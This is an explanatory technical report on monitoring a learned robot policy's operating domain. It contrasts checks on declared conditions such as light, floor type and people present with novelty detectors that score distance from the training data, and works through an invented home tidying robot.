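# Checking declared conditions versus detecting unfamiliar inputs: two ways to monitor a robot's operating domain

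## What a robot's operating domain is and why it is monitored

A robot's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work and tested it, such as the lighting, the floor surface, the objects it handles and the number of people nearby. Standards documents call this the operational design domain, or ODD. Declaring a domain doesn't keep the robot inside it, because conditions can change when a bulb burns out, someone mops the floor or a visitor brings a dog. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the robot during use. When something is wrong, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help.

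Engineers can build such a monitor in two main ways. They can write down the conditions and have the robot measure them, or they can have software compare each new camera image with the data the robot learned from. The two methods often produce different results for the same room.

### What a test of a learned policy covers

The robots in this report run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor input, and often an instruction, into actions. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring such policies, uses the notation π(a | o), meaning that the network produces an action a given an observation o. Engineers train the network on examples, commonly recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. No one writes a rule for gripping a cup, so engineers can't work out what the robot will do with a new kind of cup by reading the program. They have to run trials and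 count the successes. Each trial has an outcome Y, which is 1 if the robot reaches a successful state within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of Y over the trials they chose to run.

A robot's average success rate changes with the mix of trials, sometimes by a lot. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 results for its Gemini Robotics 2 model (since replaced by version 2.5), one humanoid with one pair of hands scored 76.3% at picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A buyer who had seen only the shelf figure would overrate the robot's work on the floor by about 30 points. With a different pair of hands, the robot scored 92% at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in. These figures cover only tested conditions, and there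 may be no figure for others, such as a wet floor.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that combine learned decision making with physical action, points out that laboratory trials restrict the objects, workspace, task length and contact with people, so a good result in them does not show that the robot suits the wider setting where a customer will use it.

Monitoring was long less important because a fence or a fixed workstation kept most of a robot's operating conditions constant. Most deployed robots are still of this kind, single-purpose industrial machines that repeat one job (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What "Safe Robot" Means*, 2026). But in September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the safety barriers that earlier Digit models required (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid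 That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Two months later the logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). These announcements show where the industry is heading, though they don't yet show that the robots operate safely. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Without a fence, some of those mistakes happen within reach of a person.

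### From roads to aircraft to robots

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the term operating domain to automotive safety, and cites J3016, the taxonomy of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. In that field, it means the conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely, including weather, geography and time of day. The European aviation regulator, EASA, then adapted the idea to machine learning in aircraft. Its definition applies to a single learned component, and covers the conditions in which that component is "specifically designed to function as intended". The network that finds the runway can therefore have a narrower operating domain than the aircraft.

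When a robot leaves its operating domain, the operator loses the evidence that it is safe, because the tests and the safety claims based on them apply only inside the domain. Leaving is not itself an accident, and Dario and colleagues point out that performance may drop outside the domain without creating a hazard.

A robot that handles objects needs a longer list of operating conditions than a car does. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the list should include the permitted tools, payloads, object classes, kinds of contact, distance to people and level of supervision, among other items, and labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad. The list should also cover the robot's own body, because a robot that succeeds with one gripper may fail with another.

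Dario and colleagues acknowledge that declaring a domain for a learned policy is awkward, because engineers usually turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the task or its conditions. If someone could list everything that makes a cup hard to pick up, an ordinary program might do the job. The declared domain of a learned policy is therefore very likely to leave out conditions that matter.

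A hypothetical tidying robot uses an arm to pick things up in a living room and put them away. Its manufacturer has declared it suitable for light between 150 and 1,500 lux (an office desk typically gets around 500), for floors of dry tile, wood or low-pile carpet, and for rooms with at most three adults and no children or pets. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes a similar real product, a $7,999 wheeled home robot that folds laundry and tidies up.

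### Three sets of inputs that do not coincide

An input is what the policy receives at a given moment, here a camera image and an instruction. One can ask three separate questions about an input, and each defines its own set of inputs.

Is it inside the declared domain? People settle that when they write the list. Does it resemble the training data? An input that is likely under the distribution the training data came from is in-distribution; an unlikely one is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The data collection settles that one, whatever anybody wrote down. And does the model handle it correctly? The inputs for which the answer is yes make up the model scope, a notion that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defined for image classifiers as

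D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)}

where X contains all possible inputs, f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) the right answer. A robot seldom has exactly one right action, so for a policy "acceptable" has to replace "equal to the right answer". The scope belongs to one particular trained network. Retrain it and the scope will probably shift, even if the declaration and the training data stay exactly the same. Nobody can map the scope completely either, since that would take the right answer for every possible input.

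Four scenes from the invented living room are enough to separate the three sets in every direction.

| Scene | Inside the declared domain? | Resembles the training data? | Does the robot act acceptably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low-pile rug printed with pictures of toys. No home in the training data had one, and the arm keeps trying to pick up a printed car. | Yes | No | No |
| A room at 120 lux. The training team recorded many evenings this dim before the manufacturer set the limit at 150, and the robot tidies normally. | No | Yes | Yes |
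| A cup in the shape of a cactus, unlike any cup in the recordings. The robot puts it on the shelf. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A plain white mug of a kind that appears in hundreds of recordings. The gripper closes too early and the mug falls. | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these scenes is far-fetched. The literature has a counterpart for each, though mostly from roads, runways and photographs.

The printed rug corresponds to a rare traffic sign in the review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. The sign is legal on the roads for which the makers declared the car, yet it turns up in so few training images that the network may never learn it. (A Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe, would be outside the declared domain altogether.)

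When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the domain they had declared for a landing system, only 7,868 of them, about 64%, lay inside. They removed the others before training. The percentage doesn't generalize to robots, since it depends on one dataset and one set of limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. But the same problem arises with robots when one team gathers the data, another writes the limits, and nobody compares the two. The network then also learns from conditions the declaration excludes. A diagram in the same paper shows the in-distribution set inside the declared domain because safety authorities recommend collecting data to match the declaration, but the paper's own count shows how far a dataset can be from meeting that recommendation.

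Guérin and colleagues show that a network can classify unfamiliar images correctly and still get familiar ones wrong. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. Images at factor 2 look different from the training images and could be called out-of-distribution, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly. A monitor that rejected them all would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The network also misclassified 6.3% of the originals, which resemble the training data as closely as any new image could.

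Robots, too, can fail even when conditions look normal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) devotes a chapter to detecting such failures in manipulation policies.

The brightness example also shows that "resembles the training data" has no natural boundary. Guérin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, with data as high-dimensional as images, even ordinary test images almost never fall geometrically between the training examples. Strictly, then, only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution, and somebody has to choose a cut-off for all other images.

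### The two monitors

A condition monitor checks measured quantities against limits written in the declared operating domain. In the tidying robot, it might raise an alarm when a light sensor measures 120 lux, below the lower limit of 150. The monitor usually consists of explicit rules that an engineer can read and verify. It often needs sensors beyond the policy's camera, because an image does not always show the relevant condition.

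A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Nobody has to write a rule for each unusual object, such as a cactus-shaped cup. The training data and the threshold determine the detector's limits.

Suppose both monitors work perfectly. The condition monitor raises an alarm on every input outside the declared domain and on no others, and the novelty detector does the same for the training distribution. In the dim room, the condition monitor produces a false alarm, meaning an alarm raised when the model would have behaved acceptably. With the printed rug, it produces a missed detection, meaning no alarm although the model's output is wrong or unsafe. The novelty detector gets both of those scenes right but raises a false alarm over the cactus cup. Neither monitor reacts to the white mug. Better sensors or a better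 score would not change these results, because the ideal monitor would instead raise an alarm exactly when the input is outside the model scope. Nobody can compute that boundary, so both monitors only approximate it, and how well each does so depends on how far the declared domain, the training distribution and the model scope overlap in a given robot.

Some researchers monitor the third boundary more directly, by looking for signs of failure in the policy itself. *Progress Probes $P^2$*, for example, trains a small linear classifier on a policy's internal activations to flag attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Such methods are related to novelty detectors, and researchers disagree about how to separate the two.

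### What authors mean by "out-of-distribution"

The same terms have conflicting senses across the sources. Hodge and colleagues of the University of York include recognising that a system has left its declared domain in OOD detection. By this definition, the light-sensor check above is OOD detection, although it involves no training data. They deliberately use the broad sense because novelty, anomaly and outlier detection all help to keep an autonomous system safe at some point in its life.

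Dario and colleagues distinguish out-of-domain inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs more strictly than most. They reserve OOD for inputs that are inside the declared domain but outside the training distribution. They call a method an OOD monitor only if it examines the input itself, possibly along with data from other sensors. They classify methods that read the network's internal features separately, as out-of-model-scope monitoring, because an alarm from such a method could mean either that the input is unusual or that the network processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

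*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a third scheme, which puts input monitoring under ODD and output monitoring under OOD. It also uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's prediction relies, whereas Guérin's test depends only on whether the output is correct.

Keeping the declared domain and the training data separate seems better for anyone who has to act on an alarm, because with a single label for both they couldn't tell which remedy is needed. If the robot has left its declared domain, someone is using it where its makers never said it would work, and the remedy is to change the room or extend the declaration and its tests. If an unfamiliar input turns up inside the domain, the more likely cause is a gap in the training data, which the developers have to fill.

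This report therefore uses "OOD" only for inputs that differ from the training data, and "outside the operating domain" for a robot that has left its declared domain. A "novelty detector" is any monitor that scores distance from the training data, whether it works on the raw image or on the network's internal features. Dario and colleagues would call the second kind an out-of-model-scope monitor, but "model scope" is used here in Guérin's sense. In these terms, the tidying robot at 120 lux is outside its operating domain with an in-distribution input, and the printed rug is an OOD input inside the domain.

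## How a condition monitor is specified and run

The tidying robot is supposed to stop work when the living room gets darker than 150 lux. Someone first has to decide that light matters and set the limit. Engineers then have to write it in a form a computer can check, pick a sensor, allow for its error and connect the result to the motors. Light seems the easiest of the robot's conditions to monitor, but problems arise at almost every step.

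### Choosing the conditions

A team can start from a published list of operating conditions. For road vehicles, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of these conditions, and the British guide *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) explains how to write descriptions that follow the standard. The taxonomy helps a team remember to include conditions such as weather and road surface, but ISO 34503 doesn't explain how to measure them because monitoring is outside its scope.

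*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts conditions for aircraft into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as wind and brightness. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude and pitch. Health parameters state whether the system must still work with a fault, such as a failed sensor. The grouping also applies to robots, and it shows a gap in the tidying robot's declaration, which covers only environmental conditions (light, floor and people) and doesn't limit the weight of an object or the wear on the gripper.

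Hazard analysis starts from the accident. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use the example of a self-parking car. They first draw a graph of what the car must be able to do and link each ability to the conditions it depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on weather, sun angle and illumination. Then they list the events that lead to and follow from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian. They use a fault tree to break the hazard into causes joined by "and" or "or", until each remaining cause corresponds to something measurable.

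For the tidying robot, the hazard might be that the arm hits someone's hand. That can happen only if a hand is within reach and the robot either fails to detect it or can't stop the arm in time. Dim light or glare could prevent detection, and a heavy load or high speed could keep the arm from stopping in time. So the tree leads to light, which the manufacturer had listed, and to payload and speed, which it hadn't.

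The tree contains only the causes its builders think of, and it doesn't supply numerical limits for them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance aligned their first limits with an industry guide to describing driving domains, in which a "very dark day" runs from 10.8 to about 107.5 lux. That range describes ambient light, so somebody still has to test a particular network to learn where it starts to fail.

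### Testing one factor at a time

The usual test is to vary one factor, keep everything else fixed, and count successes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models this way. These models are learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The study varied seven factors in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The benchmark built from the results has 10,030 tasks. Success rates for three of the models, in percent, were as follows.

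| Changed factor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | OpenVLA (no wrist camera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 76.5 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 19.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 31.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 26.8 |
| Light | 85.8 | 79.6 | 4.4 |
| Background texture | 92.4 | 78.5 | 25.3 |

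Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most overall, and neither is on the tidying robot's list. Changes in lighting did much less harm, except to models without a wrist camera. The good result for instructions is misleading. On some tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction, so it had probably not been using the instructions in the first place.

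A ranking like this depends on how much the testers vary each factor. Some of the camera shifts in LIBERO-Plus were as large as 75 degrees, and nobody can say what change in light would be equally large. To set a limit, a manufacturer needs a curve for each factor that shows how performance varies with the size of the change.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *LIBERO-RIG*. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, varying eleven factors at five severities each, with 500 episodes per condition. Averaged over factors and eight models, success fell from 93.2% with the original setup to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as severity rose. Only the mildest level stayed within 5% of the original rate. At that level, the scene camera had moved by 5 degrees of arc, or the robot's base by 1 cm and 2 degrees. A manufacturer that tolerated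 a 5% loss would have to set limits about that tight. At the middle severity, moving the scene camera to a new mount was the worst change (44.8%), while noise in the arm's reported position did no harm. These results come from simulation with one type of arm, so the order of the factors is more likely to carry over to a real robot than the exact distances and angles.

Weak points also differ between models. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that scores 96.2% on LIBERO-Plus when the arm starts in a new pose, where π0 scored 6.6%, but only 58.4% when the objects are rearranged. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reaches 88.1% under sensor noise and 9.8% when the camera moves. After Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera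 changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Someone therefore has to repeat the tests after each retraining.

### What the light limit should measure

Tests of lighting alone seem to contradict each other. In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) found success rates of 90 to 100% across changes in shadow and color and a 500-fold range of intensity. On a real robot in a lit enclosure, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports that switching off the enclosure's lamps cut the success of ACT, a common imitation-learning method, at folding a towel from 0.60 to 0.07.

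Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, also tested ACT on a real arm, along with three other policies, and dimmed the room from 519 to 45 lux. The four policies together succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The recorded images suggest that the success rate barely changed because automatic exposure on both cameras offset most of the dimming. The front camera's images were only 3% darker in the dim room, and the wrist camera's were 19% darker. Cowling did not lock the exposure to confirm this explanation, and 80 attempts are too few to rule out a real drop of ten percentage points in the success rate.

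This matters for the tidying robot because a lux meter measures the light in the room, while the policy receives camera images. If the robot's cameras adjust their exposure as Cowling's did, the robot may work well at 45 lux, and a limit of 150 lux would then cause false alarms all evening. If someone locks the exposure, the policy might fail at 300 lux without triggering an alarm. Lux readings also vary within a room. Cowling measured the same dimming as a factor of anywhere from 7.7 to 13.6, depending on where he held the meter.

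A better set of conditions would cover the camera's exposure settings and image brightness as well as lux. Cowling recommends comparing brightness, saturation and white balance with the training recordings, which is a step toward a novelty detector. In that experiment, the images taken at the "correct" 519 lux were 47% more saturated than the training images, so a lux check would have passed them. The manufacturer in the running example keeps its lux limit anyway, because customers can understand it and a cheap sensor can measure it.

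### Predicting weak points without a robot

Real trials take time, and small batches of them can miss large drops in performance. Cowling calculated that ten attempts per setting would detect a fall in success rate from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to predict a robot policy's success rate under a changed condition. They take photographs from normal operation and have an image generator edit them to show one change, such as blue lighting or a person near the table. A second model removes bad edits. The researchers then measure how far each edited image lies from normal ones in the policy's internal representation, and count it as an anomaly if that distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of normal images counted as anomalies matches the policy's normal failure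 rate. The predicted success rate is one minus the anomaly rate of the edited images. If 70 of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, the prediction is 30%.

The team tested the method on two grasping policies, with more than 500 real trials across twelve factors. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. Changing the table height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference, and the method ranked those two factors correctly. The rank correlation between predicted and real results was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average error in the predicted success rate was 0.10 and 0.19, respectively. An error of 0.19 is too large for setting a limit but small enough for choosing which conditions to prioritize for real trials or more training data. The team collected about 100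 extra recordings in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

The method cannot find a factor that leaves the picture unchanged, such as a heavier object that looks the same. People still choose the factors, so the method helps a team rank the conditions on its list but cannot add one that nobody typed into the image editor.

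### Writing the conditions as a formula

The simplest condition is a comparison between an attribute and a value, with a unit. Quantities such as light get a range, and things such as floor type get a set of permitted categories. The tidying robot's whole domain then fits on two lines:

D = (150 ≤ L ≤ 1500) ∧ (F ∈ {tile, wood, low-pile carpet}) ∧ (W = 0)
  ∧ (A ≤ 3) ∧ (C = 0) ∧ (P = 0)

L is the light in lux, F is the floor type, W is 1 if the floor is wet, and A, C and P are the numbers of adults, children and pets in the room. The sign ∧ means "and", so the robot is outside its domain if any condition is violated.

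Companies need to exchange such declarations, and ASAM, a car-industry standards association, publishes a format for them called OpenODD. OpenODD has separate terms for the declared domain and the current operational domain, which is the vehicle's actual situation. Engineers can write both in YAML, a plain-text format that people can read without training.

Once the declaration is a formula, software can check it for mistakes. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates a YAML declaration into input for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that none exist. In the paper's example, a parking assistant needs a space longer than 12 m on a curve, and it must not operate where the surface has puddles or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the lane. If the current situation is a snow-covered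 13 m space on a curve, on the shoulder, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the situation lies outside the domain.

The same tool can check whether the declaration contradicts itself when it is run without a current situation. Suppose someone adds a night mode to the tidying robot's file, with light of at most 100 lux, and joins it to the other conditions with "and". No room is both above 150 lux and below 100 lux, so the solver reports that nothing satisfies the declaration. It would not detect a typo of 15,000 for 1,500, because the resulting formula is wrong but consistent.

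When a solver checks whether the declaration and the current situation can both be true, it can assign any value to a variable that the situation's description leaves out. If the floor sensor fails and the description omits W, the solver can set W to 0 and return "satisfiable", which shows only that the robot could be inside its domain. To be sure that it is inside, engineers should have the solver check whether the same description is compatible with being *outside* the domain, and let the robot continue only if the result is "unsatisfiable".

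Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against declarations with 6 and with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. A robot with six conditions hardly needs a solver at runtime, since six comparisons give the same answer. The solver is more useful during design, when several people edit the same file.

### Rules over time

Signal temporal logic adds operators for conditions that cover a stretch of time, which a formula about a single moment can't express. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) uses a version whose operators refer only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate them without waiting for later data. "Historically" requires a condition to hold at every step of a past window, "once" requires it to hold at some step, and "since" requires one condition to have held at every step after another one did. One of its rules requires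 both wrist torque commands to have stayed within 12 newton meters throughout the last second.

The logic also produces a score. For "L is at least 150" the score is L − 150, so a room at 190 lux scores +40 and a room at 120 lux scores −30. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "historically" takes the smallest in the window. A score falling toward zero can warn the robot before a condition fails. Engineers have to rescale the conditions first, because 40 lux of margin and one adult of margin aren't comparable. SPECOLA evaluates policies in simulators, where the software can read a drawer's exact position, but a real robot has to estimate it with a sensor.

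*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) extends RLola, a language for writing monitors that account for sensor error. Engineers have used a related language, RTLola, for monitors on drones. The paper's example is an industrial robot that must stay out of part of a factory and works out its position from measured acceleration. Each measurement adds a little error, so the position becomes a range of possible values, and describing that range exactly takes more memory with every step. The paper's method replaces the exact range with a slightly larger one of simpler shape, which always contains the true position but causes some unnecessary alarms.

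Whatever the language, a monitor needs more than a limit. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, each monitored condition should come with the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or system with authority to resolve the event. The entries for the tidying robot might look like this, with invented numbers.

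| Condition | Assumption | Signal and update rate | Threshold | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | The policy succeeds as often as in trials at 150–1,500 lux | Light sensor, 10 readings per second | Below 165 or above 1,350 lux for 0.5 s | Put down any object, stop, ask for a lamp or a blind | 5 s |
| Floor type and wetness | The wheels brake as they did in trials | Classifier on floor camera, 2 images per second | Other floor or "wet" in 3 images in a row | Stop the wheels | 2 s |
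| Adults | People leave the arm enough room | People detector, 10 images per second | More than 3 in any image | Slow down and fold the arm | 1 s |
| Children and pets | Nobody grabs at the gripper | People and animal detector, 10 images per second | 1 or more in any image | Stop the arm | 0.3 s |

The robot's speed determines how quickly the monitor must detect a wet floor. If the camera covers the floor up to 1 m ahead and the robot drives at 0.4 m/s, its wheels reach a wet patch 2.5 seconds after the patch comes into view. Braking takes half a second, which leaves 2 seconds for detection. At two images per second, three images in a row take at most 1.5 seconds, so the monitor is fast enough. At 0.8 m/s, the wheels would reach the patch after 1.25 seconds, which could be before the third image. The declaration ought to limit the speed too.

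### From a sensor reading to an alarm

Suppose the light sensor's reading can be wrong by up to 10% of the true value. In a room with light level L, the reading r lies between 0.9 L and 1.1 L. To guarantee anything about L from r alone, the monitor has to allow for the worst-case error at each end of the range.

At the lower end, the worst case is a sensor that reads 10% too high, so the true value L is r / 1.1, where r is the reading. L must be at least 150, so r must be at least 165.

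At the upper end, the worst case is a sensor that reads 10% too low, so L = r / 0.9. Requiring r / 0.9 ≤ 1,500 gives r ≤ 1,350.

A reading between 165 and 1,350 lux therefore guarantees that the room is between 150 and 1,500 lux. The guarantee reduces availability somewhat, because the monitor can raise an alarm while the room is still inside the domain. In a room at 180 lux, for example, the sensor may read as low as 162 and set off an alarm. False alarms are ruled out only when the room is between about 183 and 1,227 lux.

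A manufacturer that finds this too strict can choose to accept some risk. In RLola, engineers state what share of the possible range must lie beyond a limit before the alarm goes off. A reading of 160 means the light is between 145.5 and 177.8 lux, and 14% of that range is below 150. The alarm goes off if the required share is 1%, the figure Finkbeiner and colleagues use for their factory robot, but not if it is 20%. The 14% is not a probability, because the values in the range are not known to be equally likely.

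The type of error behind the 10% also matters. Finkbeiner and colleagues follow an ISO model that splits the error into a constant calibration offset and a random part that changes with each reading. Averaging several readings shrinks the random part but leaves the offset, so if a sensor always reads 8% high, the average will also be 8% high.

Now suppose that clouds pass and the readings run 163, 168, 164, 169. A bare threshold of 165 would switch the alarm on and off with each reading, and the robot would keep starting and stopping. Engineers prevent this with a persistence time and with separate thresholds for alarm and release. The tidying robot's alarm starts when every reading in the last 0.5 seconds was below 165 lux. It ends only when every reading in the last 3 seconds was above 185. Call the first condition T and the second R. In the backward-looking logic the rule is

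alarm = (not R) since T

Someone who walks past the lamp and shades the sensor for 0.2 seconds doesn't trigger an alarm. Once an alarm has started, readings between 165 and 185 don't end it. In a room that stays at 165 lux, the reading can't exceed 181.5, so sensor error alone can't release the robot there. The upper limit needs a similar pair of thresholds, perhaps 1,350 lux to start the alarm and 1,200 to end it.

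Persistence weakens the guarantee, however. At ten readings per second, the monitor guarantees only that the light never stays below 150 lux for more than about 0.6 seconds without an alarm. A faulty lamp that drops to 100 lux for 0.4 seconds, recovers briefly and drops again would never set it off. A rule that counts the low readings over several seconds would catch this fault. A delay in detecting people is dangerous because an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm in half a second, so the detectors listed in the table for people and pets react to a single image.

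The monitor should also treat a lack of new sensor readings as a violation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information among the ways monitors fail. For example, if a light sensor froze at 400 lux in the afternoon, the monitor would still report enough light at midnight, when the room is dark.

### From an alarm to a stopped robot

When a monitor detects a broken rule, it still needs a way to stop the robot. Many robots run on ROS 2, a software platform on which programs exchange messages. A long job, such as driving to the sofa, is an "action" with a goal that one program sends and another accepts. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) place a monitor between the two programs. It holds back each request and sends a description of it to a separate checker, called an oracle, which contains the rules. If the request breaks a rule, the monitor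 blocks it and returns a valid refusal, because the requesting program would wait forever without an answer. If a rule is broken after the goal has been accepted, the monitor has to send an explicit cancellation, because blocking the progress messages would only hide the job while the robot kept moving.

In a simulated robot with wheels and an arm, the monitor allowed driving only while the arm was in a safe position, and blocked new arm movements during driving. This required no changes to the navigation or arm software. The monitor adds delay because it waits for the oracle's verdict on each message. With a fixed workload, the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions. The tests ran goals one after another, so they don't show what happens when many goals use the same oracle at once.

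The tidying robot can easily refuse its next pick-up, but an alarm is harder to handle while the arm is holding a glass, because cancelling the job leaves the arm holding it. The robot needs a new goal, to put the glass down, and a rule that blocks every goal outside the operating domain would block that one too. The rules must therefore exempt the fallback, and the fallback must work in the conditions that caused the alarm. For example, if the alarm went off because the room was too dark for the robot's camera-driven policy, putting the glass down shouldn't depend on that policy.

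### Conditions that no sensor measures

Four of the eleven hardware changes in LIBERO-RIG don't alter the camera images for a given position of the arm and objects, including a rotated calibration between camera and arm and a controller that runs at the wrong rate. Some of these conditions are easy to check once somebody lists them. A timer can measure the control rate, and the wrong rate cut the score of one policy, Cosmos Policy, from 97.3% to 41.9% on average. Other conditions can't be checked early enough. The robot can estimate an object's weight from its motor currents, but only after lifting it.

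If no usable signal exists for a condition, the condition appears only in the manual. "Do not use with worn gripper pads" may be sound advice, but the customer has to do the monitoring.

### Classifiers with operating domains of their own

No simple sensor can detect conditions such as "low-pile carpet" or "two adults and a child", so a robot usually needs a learned classifier for them. That classifier has the same weakness as the policy the monitor is supposed to check. It can also have a narrower operating domain than the robot. In an aircraft example from Kaakai and colleagues, a component for takeoff should cover altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level upward, but there is too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the runway network to zero feet and above.

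The numbers don't apply to a living room, but the same gap can occur there. Suppose the developers tested the people detector only above 200 lux. At 170 lux the light condition holds and the detector reports an empty room, but nobody has evidence that this report is reliable. The manufacturer can raise the robot's minimum light level to 200 lux, or add a sensor that works in the dark, such as a thermal camera. Either way, it has to compare the domain of every classifier in the monitor with the robot's operating domain.

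The detector still makes errors inside its domain, and the persistence rule that helped with light can make them worse. If the detector finds a child in 95% of images and its errors are independent, a rule that requires detection in ten consecutive images detects the child only 60% of the time. Stopping on any single detection would almost never miss the child, but if 1% of images produce a false detection, a robot processing ten images per second would stop every ten seconds on average. Real errors are also not independent, so the detector may miss a child half hidden by the sofa in all ten images, and then no rule for combining the results will help.

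### Limits that depend on one another

The formula D treats each condition separately, as if the limits on one never depended on the value of another. Aircraft engineers have long allowed for such dependence. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the flight envelope, which shows the permitted combinations of altitude and speed, is an irregular hexagon, so the highest permitted speed depends on the altitude.

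Robot policies have the same problem. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and compared the results with what the single changes would predict if they acted independently. For example, the table's figures for changed light (85.8%) and image noise (76.7%) predict about 68% for the two together (0.858 × 0.767 / 0.971). Results for the pairs they tested were consistently lower than such predictions, so a room can pass every separate limit and still be too difficult.

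Engineers can write a dependence between conditions into the formula. For example, (L < 300) → (v ≤ 0.2) means that in light below 300 lux the robot may drive at no more than 0.2 m/s. Finding these rules takes more work than writing them. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, so running 20 trials per pair takes 3,800 trials, and these don't test how three or more conditions interact.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trained a decision tree on simulated parking runs to learn such rules. Under one rule, the car is inside its domain at up to 43.79 km/h, given certain values for lighting, fog and sun angle. However, the printed rules conflict. At 60 km/h in light rain, with the other values unchanged, one rule puts the car outside its domain and another puts it inside. The authors may have left out an upper speed limit when they simplified the tree. A solver check like VeriODD's could have found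 the conflict, which is a reason to run one on learned limits before using them in a monitor. Other researchers compute the whole domain from recorded data, which makes the method more like novelty detection.

### An incomplete list

Kaakai and colleagues have a name for inputs that satisfy every declared parameter but that a complete declaration would have excluded. They call them "Novelty" data, and attribute them to a domain that its authors described with too few parameters. (The term has nothing to do with a novelty detector's score. Such an input may look quite ordinary.)

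The rug with printed toys is close to this case. The light is 400 lux, the floor is dry low-pile carpet, one adult is reading on the sofa, and D is true. Every sensor works and every margin is respected, yet the arm tries to pick up a printed car. The manufacturer can add "no printed rugs" to the declaration, along with a classifier to recognize them, but only after someone has seen the robot fail and reported it.

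## How a novelty detector scores inputs against the training data

The rug with printed toys passed every check because nobody had listed printed rugs. A novelty detector might flag it because no rug like it appears in the policy's training recordings.

To build a novelty detector, engineers decide which numbers describe an input and fit a model of those numbers to the training data. The detector then uses the model to compute a score for each new input. Engineers also choose how high the score may go, and for how long, before the robot stops.

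### What to compare

A 640 by 480 pixel color image contains 921,600 numbers. If a detector compared each number with its counterpart in the training recordings, moving a cushion would count as a large change, even though it doesn't affect the robot's work. Engineers therefore first reduce each image to a smaller set of numbers, called features.

The simplest features are image statistics such as average brightness, contrast and saturation, and researchers have used thresholds on them in flight. These statistics take little computation, and an engineer can tell what an unusual value means. But they discard nearly all of the image's content, so a printed rug in ordinary colors would probably pass as familiar.

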